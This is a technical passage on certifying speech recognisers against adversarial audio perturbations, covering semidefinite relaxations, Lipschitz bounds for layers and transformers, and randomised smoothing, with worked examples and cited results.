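Carlini and Wagner measured the peak of the waveform perturbation, and Nafez and colleagues capped it at every sample. The rest of this section uses the definitions to derive how much the fitted projections help against such attackers, without measuring it on speech.

For a frame of 1,200 numbers, a cap of ε on every sample and a cap of ε on every DCT coefficient allow the same maximum energy, 1,200ε². But the cap on coefficients limits each frequency to ε², so an attacker who uses all the energy has to put much of it into frequencies that the projection discards. The cap on samples lets the attacker concentrate energy on one frequency that the projection keeps.

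A single cosine wave with unit ℓ2 norm has an ℓ1 norm of about 0.90√n in the waveform basis, or 31.2 for n = 1,200, because its amplitude is √(2/n) and the absolute value of a cosine averages 2/π. Any projection that keeps the wave has at least that norm. An attacker can exploit this by adding a square wave of height ε at the same frequency, which puts 81% of its energy into the cosine's coefficient. The norm can't exceed 34.6, so a projection that keeps a single frequency in full can enlarge the certified radius by at most 11%, compared with 42% to 63% in the DCT basis.

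Sparse PCA may mix several cosine waves in each component, so a fitted subspace may not contain any single wave exactly. In principle, a mixture of waves could cancel over most of the frame and have a smaller ℓ1 norm. Ricaud and Torrésani review the uncertainty principles that limit this cancellation. A signal cannot be sparse in two very different bases at once. The number of nonzero DCT coefficients times the number of nonzero samples is at least n/2, which is 600 here. A component made of six cosine waves is therefore nonzero on at least 100 of the 1,200 samples.

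The way speech is cut into frames sets a stronger limit. Frame boundaries fall at arbitrary moments in the speech, so a projection P fitted to many frames should treat all positions within the frame nearly alike. In the waveform basis, every diagonal entry of P should then be close to r/n, which is 1/6 for rank 200. The projection that keeps the 200 lowest DCT coefficients has such a diagonal except near the ends of the frame.

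Suppose the diagonal entries are exactly equal. A random normal vector in the subspace then has samples with variance r/n, so its ℓ1 norm averages √(2/π) · √(rn), while its length averages at most √r. Some unit vector in the subspace must therefore have an ℓ1 norm of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}\approx27.6 .$$

So the true waveform norm of such a projection lies between 27.6 and 34.6, whichever frequencies it keeps.

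The semidefinite certificate does even worse. The matrix X = (n/r)P is positive semidefinite and has ones on its diagonal, so it is feasible for the primal program, and its value there is

$$\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}X_{ij}=\frac nr\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}^2=\frac nr\cdot r=n .$$

The certified norm is therefore exactly √n = 34.6, the same as for an unprojected frame. Up to about a fifth of this figure may be an overestimate, but no choice of weights can reduce it. Unequal weights help only when some inputs matter more than others, which is hardly the case for the samples in a frame, though it is for the DCT coefficients of speech.

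Enlarging its cap does not make the DCT certificate useful either. A constant perturbation of ε on every sample puts all its energy into the zero-frequency coefficient, which equals 34.6ε. A DCT cap that covers every permitted waveform perturbation must be at least that large. Multiplying 34.6ε by the smallest certified norm gives a bound of 737ε, which is 21 times the trivial waveform bound of 34.6ε.

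A projection can have a small norm in the waveform basis only if it weights some moments more than others. For example, keeping only 200 samples gives a norm of 14.1 but discards five sixths of every frame.

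## From a linear map to a deep speech encoder

A certified norm applies to one matrix, but a speech encoder consists of many matrices with nonlinear functions between them. Three methods extend the bound to the whole network: multiplying the norms of the layers, bounding the network's gradient, or relaxing all the activations together in one semidefinite program. Each works to some extent on small networks that classify handwritten digits. Speech encoders are far larger and contain parts that can amplify a small change enormously, so a certificate published in 2026 for language detection in speech covers changes to the encoder's output, not to the audio.

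### Multiplying the norms of the layers

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change that it allows. In ℓ2 norms, the constant of a linear layer is its largest singular value. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common nonlinear function between layers, replaces negative numbers with zero and has a constant of 1. If one layer stretches a change by at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, the two together stretch it by at most L₁L₂. For K layers,

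$$\mathrm{Lip}(f_K\circ\cdots\circ f_1)\;\le\;\prod_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{Lip}(f_k).$$

When the attacker's budget limits the change to each input entry, the first layer contributes its ∞→2 norm to the product. Each later layer contributes its largest singular value, because the change it receives already has bounded ℓ2 length. The semidefinite relaxation is therefore needed only for the first layer, where it overestimates the norm by at most 25%, and the large errors come from multiplying the layers' norms together.

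Multiplying the layers' norms can greatly overestimate a network's Lipschitz constant, because the product is exact only if a change leaves each layer in the direction that the next layer amplifies most. For example, a network on two numbers might have ten layers that alternate between the matrices diag(2, ½) and diag(½, 2), with a ReLU after each. Every layer has norm 2, so the product is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. But each layer halves the entry that the previous one doubled, so after ten layers both entries are back to their original size, apart from negative entries, which the ReLUs have set to zero. The true constant is therefore 1. Although each norm is exact, the bound is 1,024 times too large, or 60 dB, and it shrinks a certified radius by the same factor.

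Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, measured an even larger loss on a trained network that classifies handwritten digits. It has eight layers, with 64 ReLUs in each hidden layer. When the change to each pixel is capped, the product of the norms gives an upper bound of 82 million on the Lipschitz constant of one output score. Semidefinite programming gives an upper bound of 8,327, so the product is at least 9,900 times too large, an average of more than threefold per layer. The largest gradient norm among 200,000 random inputs is 1,131.

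One can avoid the problem by building the network entirely from layers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, for example by keeping every weight matrix orthogonal during training. Brau and colleagues survey ways to do this. The product of these constants is then at most 1 at any depth, and a classifier whose top score leads by a margin m has a certified ℓ2 radius of m/√2. Training must also increase the margins, or the certified radii will be correct but close to zero. A recogniser trained in the ordinary way has an unknown Lipschitz constant, and nothing in its training keeps that constant small.

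### Bounding the gradient of the whole network

A tighter bound looks at how steeply the final score can change. Let f be the score of a wrong class minus the score of the right one, so that an attack succeeds when f becomes positive. If no input entry changes by more than ε, then

$$f(x+\delta)\;\le\;f(x)+\varepsilon\,\max_{\tilde x}\|\nabla f(\tilde x)\|_1 ,$$

where the maximum runs over all permitted inputs. The ℓ1 norm appears because the best perturbation matches the sign of every entry of the gradient.

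Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, bounded this maximum for networks with one hidden layer, f(x) = vᵀσ(Wx). Here σ is an activation function, such as the ReLU, whose slope always lies between 0 and 1. The gradient is Wᵀdiag(v)s, where s lists the slopes of the hidden units. The slopes depend on the input in a complicated way, so the method lets each take any value between 0 and 1:

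$$\max_{s\in[0,1]^m,\;t\in[-1,1]^d}\ t^\top W^\top\mathrm{diag}(v)\,s .$$

The vector t turns the ℓ1 norm into a sum of products. Substituting s = (1 + s′)/2, with every entry of s′ between −1 and 1, gives a quadratic maximisation over a cube, so the relaxation from the linear case applies. For a 784-pixel image and a network with 500 hidden units, the matrix has 1,285 rows, about the size of the matrix for a speech frame.

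The program depends only on the weights, so one solution for each pair of classes covers every image. A general-purpose solver took about ten minutes per pair and eight hours for all 45. Raghunathan and colleagues avoided running the solver during training by adding the dual bound to the objective. Any values of the dual variables give a valid bound, so each training step only has to compute a few largest eigenvalues.

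The resulting network misclassified 4.2% of clean MNIST images. The certificate proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most ε = 0.1 could raise the error above 35%, while PGD raised it to about 15%. The certificate was of little use for networks trained in other ways. One such network had a PGD error of 22% and a certified error of 93%.

The π/2 guarantee does not apply here because the matrix in this program is not positive semidefinite. Wang and colleagues instead use Grothendieck's constant, K_G, to show that the relaxation overestimates the maximum over s and t by a factor of at most K_G. That maximum may itself exceed the network's true Lipschitz constant, because there may be no real input that produces the worst combination of slopes. No efficient method can close this second gap in general, since approximating the true Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network within any constant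 factor is NP-hard for ℓ∞ perturbations, according to a proof by Jordan and Dimakis that Wang and colleagues cite.

For deeper networks, the semidefinite programs track how a change spreads from layer to layer. If the input of a ReLU changes by Δy, its output changes by some Δz between 0 and Δy, which one can write as

$$\Delta z\,(\Delta z-\Delta y)\le 0 .$$

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues proposed in 2019, multiplies each of these inequalities by a nonnegative number and searches for the numbers that give the smallest ℓ2 Lipschitz bound. Wang and colleagues proved that for one hidden layer, LipSDP is the dual of the natural relaxation, with the same worst-case factor of √(π/2) as the ∞→2 norm. They also built the version for ℓ∞ perturbations that gave the figure of 8,327 above, which took about five and a half minutes per class to compute.

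Pauli and colleagues showed in 2022 that the most precise of LipSDP's several variants does not always give an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The duality proof supports the less precise variant, LipSDP-Neuron. An invalid inequality among the constraints makes a bound look tighter, so a tighter bound alone is no evidence that a certificate is sound.

### Relaxing all activations together

The gradient program does not depend on the input, so it cannot take advantage of ReLUs that stay off throughout the permitted region. The joint relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues can. It describes a ReLU with input y and output z by three conditions:

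$$z\ge0,\qquad z\ge y,\qquad z\,(z-y)=0 .$$

The equation forces z to be either 0 or y, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. If we stack the number 1, all inputs and all activations in one vector u, every condition is linear in the entries of the matrix P = uuᵀ. As with a single linear map, the relaxation drops only the condition that P has rank one.

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is small enough to compare the methods by hand. Raghunathan and colleagues use

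$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$$

to explain why a joint relaxation helps. The table gives the upper bound that each method proves on f when each input can change by at most ε, first around (0, 0) and then around (−3ε, 0), where both ReLUs stay off whatever the attacker does.

| Method | Around (0, 0) | Around (−3ε, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| True maximum | 2ε | 0 |
| Joint semidefinite relaxation | 2.41ε | 0.33ε |
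| Gradient semidefinite relaxation | 2.41ε | 2.41ε |
| Product of norms | 2.83ε | 2.83ε |
| Linear programming | 3ε | 0 |

Linear programming encloses each ReLU separately in a triangle. Around the origin, this lets both ReLUs be large at once, although the first is large only when x₂ is positive and the second only when x₂ is negative. The joint semidefinite relaxation includes products of different variables, so it rules out some of these impossible combinations. Around the second point, the triangles give the exact answer, while the joint relaxation gives a looser bound. Adding the triangles' upper edges to the semidefinite program combines the advantages of both methods, giving bounds of 2.41ε around the origin and 0 around the second point.

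The semidefinite relaxation's advantage over linear programming grows with the size of the network. Raghunathan and colleagues consider a network with d inputs, one hidden layer of m units and random weights of ±1, where each input can vary between −1 and 1. Linear programming gives a bound of at least md/2, while the semidefinite bound is, with high probability, at most a constant times m√d + d√m. When m = d, the ratio of the first bound to the second grows as √d. However, the proof bounds the semidefinite value by √d times the norms of the two layers, which is the same bound that multiplying norms gives. On these random networks, even multiplying norms gives a tighter bound than linear programming once the network is large enough, so the theorem mostly shows a weakness of treating each ReLU separately.

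Tests on trained networks give stronger evidence for the joint relaxation. On the network trained with the gradient certificate, it lowered the proven upper bound on worst-case error from 35% to 20%, close to the 15% error that PGD attacks caused. On another network, trained to suit linear programming, its bound was 20%, compared with 22% for linear programming and 93% for the gradient bound. For the four-layer network whose certified error was 18%, the program also needed lower and upper limits on every hidden unit, without which the certified error was above 90%.

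The computation took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, five times as long as linear programming. Standard solvers could not handle the convolutional networks that were then the most robust.

### Exact for one layer, loose for two

*On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) analyzes when the joint relaxation is exact. It uses a variant of the attack problem in which the attacker seeks the smallest change to an input that brings the network's output within a distance ρ of a chosen target. The relaxation again replaces numbers with vectors, and it is exact only if all the vectors in the optimal solution lie along one line.

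With a single hidden layer, Zhang proves that this happens under fairly mild conditions, such as when ρ is small compared with the target's entries and the input is not too far from the target. With several layers, the relaxation is usually loose, as we can see by applying a ReLU twice. The second ReLU does not change the output, so the true answer stays the same. But it changes the set of vectors the relaxation allows from a ball to one side of a hyperbola, and the best vector in the new set may no longer lie on the line.

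Zhang tested 1,000 cases on a convolutional digit classifier. The relaxation of the first layer was exact in every case at suitable values of ρ, but the relaxation of two or more layers was never exact. For the ordinary attack problem, in which any wrong answer counts, Zhang found the relaxation generally loose even with one hidden layer, as in the example with two ReLUs.

Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, note that the relaxation becomes increasingly loose as depth grows.

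### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Older semidefinite verifiers solve a separate program for every wrong class of every input. A digit needs nine programs, and an image from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, needs 99. The CTC head described at the start of the report would need 21,253 for each 80 milliseconds of speech. Boyer and colleagues replace these with one program. They add a variable β_j for each wrong class, require exactly one β_j to be 1 and the rest to be 0, and minimise the right class's score minus the selected class's score. The minimum is the smallest margin over all wrong classes. They then relax the products of the β_j with the hidden units in the same way as the ReLUs.

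They also shrink the program by removing ReLUs whose state no permitted perturbation can change, because a ReLU that is always off outputs zero and one that is always on is a linear function of the previous layer. Finally, they use a smaller matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers instead of a single matrix for the whole network, and include the triangle constraints.

The table compares the new program with two earlier semidefinite verifiers that solve one program per class. It lists how many correctly classified images each method certified and the average time per image.

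| Network and budget | New program | Earlier, with extra constraints | Earlier, without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 9 layers of 100 units, ε = 0.026 | 25 of 96, 5,896 s | 41 of 96, 3,699 s | 41 of 96, 559 s |
| Digits, 9 layers of 200 units, ε = 0.015 | 71 of 100, 5,054 s | 56 of 100, 12,184 s | 56 of 100, 906 s |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 0.001 | 121 of 139, 2,091 s | 92,776 s for one image | 72,136 s for one image |

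The new program helps most when there are many classes. On the smallest network it was slower than both earlier methods and certified fewer images, partly because removing the always-on units loosens some constraints. All three networks are fully connected and use ReLUs. Even the new program takes 30 to 90 minutes per image on a 64-core machine.

Boyer and colleagues cite SDP-CROWN, a June 2025 method by Chiu and colleagues that aims to give bound propagation the tightness of semidefinite programming without the solver. Bound propagation computes simple lower and upper limits one layer at a time, which is much faster than solving a semidefinite program.

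Speech encoders can make the matrix in the relaxation very large. Chaksangchaichot's encoder outputs 768 numbers for every 80 milliseconds, or 96,000 for ten seconds of audio. If its hidden layers are at least that wide, the matrix for one pair of layers has about 37 billion entries or more, compared with about 160,000 for a pair of 200-unit layers. The ReLU constraints also do not cover the encoder's other operations, each of which needs its own bound.

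### Log-mel features near silence

Log-mel features, the logarithms of the power in each frequency band, are not linear in the samples, but the certified norm of a linear map can still bound how far they change. For one band, let B be the matrix that windows the frame, takes its Fourier transform and weights the frequencies in the band, so that the power is ‖Bx‖₂². Let a = ‖Bx‖₂ be the amplitude of the clean band, and let r = ε‖B‖_{∞→2} be the most that a perturbation can add to it. By the triangle inequality, the perturbed amplitude lies between a − r and a + r. When r < a, the natural logarithm of the power therefore changes by at most

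$$-2\log\!\left(1-\frac{r}{a}\right).$$

If r is 10% of a, the feature can fall by at most 0.21 and rise by at most 0.19. If r is 90% of a, it can fall by up to 4.6. Once r reaches a, the bound no longer rules out a perturbation that cancels the band completely and sends the logarithm towards minus infinity. In practice, a recogniser replaces very small powers with a fixed floor, but with a floor of 10⁻¹⁰ the logarithm can still change 200,000 times as fast as the amplitude.

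A single Lipschitz constant for this step is therefore useless, because the quietest possible sound determines it. Bounds computed for a particular recording are much better. They are tight for the loud bands of a vowel but loose for pauses and for bands where the speaker produces almost no sound. In those quiet regions, an attacker can change the features a lot with a very faint signal.

### Convolutions, attention and normalisation

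Many speech encoders pass the features through a few convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every position. These layers are the easiest to bound. Brau and colleagues explain that the Fourier transform splits a convolution that wraps around at the ends into a separate small matrix for each frequency. The layer's norm is the largest singular value among those matrices, so computing it doesn't require building the huge matrix for the whole recording.

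Self-attention, the main operation of a transformer, is much harder to bound because it multiplies inputs by one another. For each position in the sequence, it computes a score against every other position by multiplying their vectors together. It then uses the softmax function to turn the scores into weights that sum to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the vectors. The softmax does not cause the difficulty, since *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) gives its Lipschitz constant as ½ in every ℓp norm.

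Self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, as an example with two positions shows. Let the positions hold the single numbers 0 and R, and set all the layer's weight matrices to 1. Both scores at the first position are 0, so its output is the average, R/2. Now change the 0 to a small number t. The two scores then differ by about tR, which moves about tR/4 of the weight from the first number to the second. Since the numbers are about R apart, this moves the output by about tR²/4, and the change in the first number itself adds t/2. The layer therefore amplifies the change by a factor of ½ + R²/4, which is 25.5 for R = 10 and 2,500.5 for R = 100, and grows without limit as R increases.

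Self-attention does have a Lipschitz constant when its inputs are limited in size. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) collects several bounds on this constant, which grow with input size and sequence length. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that the size restriction matters little in practice, since a language model has only finitely many possible input vectors. This argument is less reassuring for speech models, whose input vectors come from continuous sound, so a certificate has to prove a limit on their size. The bound also gets weaker as the recording gets longer.

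Layer normalisation appears to supply that limit, which restricts amplification in the attention layer, but it can itself amplify a change in its input. It subtracts the mean from each vector and divides by the standard deviation, so before any learned rescaling a vector of 768 numbers has length at most √768 ≈ 27.7. Dividing by a small standard deviation amplifies any change in the vector, and Brau and colleagues point out that the gain grows without bound as the variance approaches zero. Implementations add a small constant to the variance before taking the square root, but with a constant of 10⁻⁵ the gain can still reach 316.

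The shortcuts in a transformer also loosen the bound. Each shortcut adds a branch's input to its output, so the bound on the sum's Lipschitz constant is 1 plus the branch's constant. An encoder of 12 blocks, each with one shortcut around the attention and one around the feed-forward layers, has 24 shortcuts. Even if every branch had a constant of only 1, each sum would have a bound of 2, and the product would be 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million.

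Several redesigned transformers avoid these problems:

- L2 attention scores two vectors by the negative squared distance between them. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), its constant no longer depends on the size of the inputs, though it still depends on the sequence length.
- LipsFormer uses cosine similarity for the scores, replaces layer normalisation with a version that only centres the vectors, and gives each shortcut a weight. If the output is (1 − w)x + w·g(x) and g has a constant of 1, the whole block also has a constant of at most 1.
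- *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) limits the weight matrices during training and divides the attention scores by the dimension instead of its square root. Attention then has a constant of 1 if its inputs have unit norm, and otherwise at most max(1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)), where q, k and v are the layer's queries, keys and values.

None of these changes yields a certificate for an existing recogniser, because its weights were trained for the original design. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they considered the redesigns more useful for stable training than for certification.

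### A certificate that starts after the encoder

In *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition*, Feng, Tan and Pilanci (2026) leave the encoder out of their main guarantee. They address a common failure of multilingual recognisers such as Whisper, which may mistake accented English for Malay and transcribe it in the wrong language. Their detector averages the encoder's output vectors into one vector h and passes it through a small ReLU network with one hidden layer. Whisper's decoder then writes the transcript in the predicted language.

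Feng and colleagues train the small network by solving a convex problem, whose penalty also serves as a certificate. Let B be the sum of the lengths of the weight vectors in the solution. If h moves by δ, no language's score can change by more than B‖δ‖₂, so the lead of the top language shrinks by at most twice that amount. The prediction therefore stays the same whenever

$$\|\delta\|_2\;<\;\frac{\text{margin}}{2B}.$$

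For example, with a margin of 4 and B = 10, the certified radius is 0.2. The bound is still a product of layer norms, summed over the hidden units. It can be useful here because the network has only two layers and the training penalises B directly. The solver does not need to reach the optimum, since any permitted solution gives a valid B.

In a test with five languages and 24 accents, the detector raised Whisper-small's language detection accuracy from 72% to 97%, and the word error rate fell from 139% to 32%. The test covered natural variation between speakers, so these results provide little evidence of robustness to an attacker. The certificate guarantees only that the detected language stays the same within the certified radius, and the transcribed words may still change.

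Dividing the radius by a Lipschitz constant for the encoder extends the guarantee to the audio. Feng and colleagues include this step in their theorem, but they warn that such constants can be "highly pessimistic" for deep transformers and treat the resulting audio radii as conservative diagnostics.

For the 12-block encoder with a constant of 1 in every branch, averaging over the 125 vectors in ten seconds of speech reduces the bound from 16.8 million to 1.5 million, because averaging T vectors divides the ℓ2 bound by √T. A radius of 0.2 at the encoder's output then becomes about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ at its input. If the input were the waveform, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the smallest possible change to a 16-bit recording would be one step in one sample, or 3 × 10⁻⁵, which is about 230 times the certified radius. The certificate would therefore cover no altered recording.

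## From a bounded representation to a guaranteed transcript

A bound on how far an attacker can move a representation guarantees the output only if no movement within that bound changes the next stage's output. For a classifier, which picks one answer from a fixed list, one can compute or at least bound how far the representation can move before the answer changes. A transcript has far too many alternatives for that, and the certificates that researchers have computed for speech cover single words, speakers and kinds of reply. Most of them use randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and needs no Lipschitz constant for the encoder.

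### The distance to a decision boundary

Suppose a classifier gives each class k the score s_k = w_k · z + b_k, where z is the representation, and class A has the highest score. Class k can overtake A only if z moves by at least

$$\frac{s_A-s_k}{\|w_A-w_k\|_2}.$$

The smallest of these values over all k is the distance d from z to the nearest decision boundary. If z is a projection Πx of the input x, and the attacker can change each entry of x by at most ε, then z moves by at most ε‖Π‖_{∞→2}, so the answer stays the same whenever ε‖Π‖_{∞→2} < d.

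Suppose A leads the runner-up by 2, their weight vectors differ by a vector of length 4, and every other boundary is further away. Then d = 2/4 = 0.5. Suppose also that the projection has a norm of 22.9, which is near the middle of the values certified on speech frames in the DCT basis. With a cap of 0.02, z moves by at most 0.458, too little to change the answer. With a cap of 0.03, z could move by up to 0.687, which is more than d, so the certificate fails. There may still be no attack, because the direction in which z can move furthest may not point towards the boundary.

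When there is a deep network between the projection and the scores, the boundary is curved and no formula gives the distance to it. Dividing the lead by a Lipschitz constant gives a lower bound on that distance, as in the language detector of Feng and colleagues. For a deep encoder, however, this bound is usually close to zero.

### Why a transcript has no single margin

A recogniser with a CTC head makes one classification per vector, which is 125 classifications for ten seconds of speech at one vector every 80 milliseconds. If every vector keeps its top label, the transcript can't change, but this condition is much stricter than necessary. The label sequences "a a b b" and "a b b b" both produce the transcript "a b", as do 13 other sequences of four labels. At the boundary between two sounds, the scores of two labels cross, so the margin there may be close to zero even though moving the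 crossing point by one vector wouldn't change the transcript. A certificate based on the smallest of the 125 margins would often fail for this reason alone.

A better certificate would compare whole transcripts by adding up the probabilities of all the label sequences that produce each one. But with 21,253 labels besides the blank, there are about 10¹³⁰ possible transcripts of 30 labels, and the certificate would have to rule out every one.

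A decoder that writes the transcript piece by piece is easier to certify in one respect. As long as the earlier pieces stay the same, only the change in the audio can affect the decoder's next choice. One can therefore certify the pieces in order, and the transcript's certified radius is the smallest radius of any piece. This argument works for a decoder that always takes the highest-scoring piece. Many decoders instead keep several partial transcripts and choose among them at the end, so a certificate for them must also cover the ranking of the candidates.

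The smallest perturbation that changes the transcript may only replace "okay" with "OK", while removing the word "not" may require a much larger one. A useful guarantee therefore has to specify which changes count: any change of text, a word error rate above some limit, or the loss of a particular word.

### Classifying noisy copies

Randomised smoothing replaces a classifier f with a smoothed one. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every entry of the input, repeats this many times, and returns the answer that f gives most often. Let p_A be the probability of the most frequent answer and p_B that of the runner-up. The smoothed answer then stays the same for every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

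$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Bigr),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. Most implementations use the cautious value p_B = 1 − p_A, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The formula comes from a worst case. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Among all classifiers with the same p_A, the one that loses the most copies to this shift has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its share for A falls to

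$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which reaches one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Any other classifier keeps at least this share.

If σ = 0.25 and f returns the same answer on 97.7% of the noisy copies, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2 and the radius is 0.5. If the share falls to 84.1%, the radius is 0.25. The calculation doesn't involve the layers of f, so it works equally well for attention, layer normalisation and log-mel features, whose Lipschitz constants are huge or infinite.

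In exchange, the guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, and it holds with high confidence instead of certainty, because p_A has to be estimated from samples. Even if f gives all N noisy copies the same label, the usual lower bound on p_A at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/N). This limits the certified radius to 2.46σ for 1,000 copies, 3.20σ for 10,000 and 4σ for about 218,000. Adding more noise also increases the radius, until f starts to misclassify the noisy copies.

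### From an ℓ2 radius to a cap on every entry

Smoothing gives an ℓ2 radius, and the ∞→2 norm converts it into an ℓ∞ radius. Suppose the smoothed classifier g projects its noisy input before classifying it, so that its answer depends on x only through Πx, and suppose g has an ℓ2 radius of R at x. Since Π² = Π,

$$\Pi(x+\delta)=\Pi(x+\Pi\delta),$$

and g gives the same answer for the perturbation δ as for Πδ. If no entry of δ exceeds ε, the length of Πδ is at most ε‖Π‖_{∞→2}. The answer is therefore unchanged whenever

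$$\varepsilon<\frac{R}{\|\Pi\|_{\infty\to2}} .$$

Replacing the norm with the upper bound from the semidefinite program only makes the radius smaller, so the result remains valid.

For a single frame with R = 0.5 and a certified norm of 22.9, the attacker may change every DCT coefficient by up to 0.022. Without the projection, the divisor is √1,200 instead of 22.9, and the permitted change is only 0.014. A classifier that reads a whole second of speech, or 40 frames, has one radius for all of them, while the norm grows by a factor of √40. With R still 0.5, the permitted change per coefficient falls to 0.0035 with the projection and 0.0023 without it. These figures apply only in the DCT basis, because in the waveform basis the certified norm of such a projection is close to the trivial value.

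The projection can also increase R itself. In a frame of n numbers, noise of standard deviation σ has a length of about σ√n, which a projection of rank r reduces to about σ√r. Awasthi and colleagues argue that σ can therefore grow by a factor of up to √(n/r) without obscuring the signal. For r = 200 and n = 1,200, this factor is 2.45. On CIFAR-10 photographs, about half of √(n/r) worked best, which made the noise only 13% stronger than usual. With their method, a classifier that certified 35% of the images at a radius of 1.0 had an accuracy of about 65% on clean images, compared with about 50% for the best earlier method. They did not repeat this experiment on speech.

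### Why smoothing alone loses a factor of √n

Gaussian noise gives an ℓ2 guarantee, but three papers from 2020, cited by Awasthi and colleagues, show that no other noise avoids the loss of √n in the worst case.

Suppose that smoothing with noise η, of any distribution, can certify arbitrary classifiers against perturbations of at most ε in each entry. Noisy copies of x and x + δ must then be hard to distinguish for every permitted δ, since otherwise some classifier could answer differently on the two. Take δ = εs, where s is a vector of n signs. This perturbation shifts s · η by εn. If s · η usually varied by much less than that, a classifier could detect the shift with a threshold. The typical size of s · η must therefore be at least a constant times εn.

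This must hold for every choice of signs. The average of (s · η)² over all choices equals the total energy of the noise, Ση_i². The noise energy must therefore be at least a constant times ε²n², or ε²n per entry, so the noise on each entry must exceed the cap by a factor of order √n.

For one second of speech, or 16,000 samples, √n is about 126. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies agree, the Gaussian noise has to be about 40 times as strong as the cap it certifies, and 125 times as strong for ten seconds of speech. Nafez and colleagues let an attacker change each sample by up to 4.5% of the recording's root-mean-square amplitude. Certifying that cap by smoothing the waveform would require noise at about 1.8 times the amplitude of the speech for one second and 5.6 times for ten seconds, and few recognisers could transcribe anything from such noisy copies.

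The argument applies to certificates that use no information about the classifier except its outputs on noisy copies of the input. A projection Π avoids this argument by restricting the classifier, so the noise no longer has to mask the parts of δ that Π removes. A particular network may also be far more robust than smoothing can prove.

### Certificates for words, speakers and replies

*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced PROVER, which provides the most direct certificate for speech and uses no smoothing. It verifies long short-term memory (LSTM) networks that recognise single spoken words. These networks read the frames in order and carry a state from one to the next. PROVER places linear lower and upper bounds on every nonlinear operation, including the squaring and the logarithm that turn the waveform into spectral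 features.

Three later works smooth larger systems. *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations* (Korzh, Karimov and colleagues, 2024) certifies which speaker a system identifies. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) certifies the classification of spoken keywords and environmental sounds. *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) certifies how a spoken-dialogue system responds.

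| System and data | What stays fixed | Norm and size | Share certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, spoken digits | the digit | ℓ∞ on waveform samples, −80 dB | 70% of correctly classified clips |
| LSTM, 35 command words | the word | ℓ∞ on waveform samples, −100 dB | 46% of correctly classified clips |
| Speaker encoders, VoxCeleb | the nearest of 1,118 enrolled speakers | ℓ2 on the waveform, σ = 0.01 | published only as curves |
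| Convolutional network, 12 keyword classes | the keyword class | ℓ2 on the waveform, median radius 0.064 | 92.1% of all clips, at any radius above zero |
| Dialogue agent, English conversations | one of nine kinds of reply | ℓ2 on the encoder's vectors, radius 0.5 | 47.0% of decisions |

The decibel figures for PROVER compare the peak of the perturbation with the peak of the recording. At −100 dB, the perturbation can be at most 0.33 of an integer step, even for a 16-bit recording with the maximum peak of 32,768, so the certificates for command words cover no altered recording in that format. At −80 dB, the limit is about three steps for the loudest recording and one step for a recording that peaks at 10,000.

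Ryou and colleagues show how much precision depends on how the features are bounded. When PROVER used plain intervals instead of linear bounds for the squaring and the logarithm, the share of certified digits at −80 dB fell from 70% to 20%. Intervals don't capture that the features all come from the same samples and so can't all take their worst values at once. PROVER can also compute five bounds for each operation in the LSTM and search for the mixture that best separates the right word from the wrong ones. This search doubled the number of certified digits at −70 dB.

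Length is a greater obstacle for this method, because errors in the bounds accumulate from frame to frame. On images of handwritten digits cut into strips, PROVER certified 91% when the network read four strips and 63% when it read seven, with the same perturbation allowed per pixel. The spoken digits averaged about 15 frames, whereas a typical recogniser divides ten seconds of speech into about 1,000.

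The speaker certificate combines smoothing with a margin. An encoder turns a three-second clip into a vector of length 1, and the system picks the enrolled speaker whose average vector, or centroid, is nearest. Korzh and colleagues average the encoder's outputs over up to 100,000 noisy copies. Let m be the distance from this average to the plane halfway between the two nearest centroids. The identified speaker stays the same within an ℓ2 radius of

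$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+m}{2}\right).$$

The radius is small even under good conditions. If the average lies exactly on the right centroid and the next one is perpendicular to it, m is 0.707 and the radius is 1.05σ, or 0.0105 at the default σ of 0.01. For three seconds of speech with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.05, on a scale where samples run from −1 to 1, that is an SNR of about 60 dB. The certificate also covers only perturbations of one recording. A new recording of the same speaker needs its own certificate, and a deepfake of the voice is not covered.

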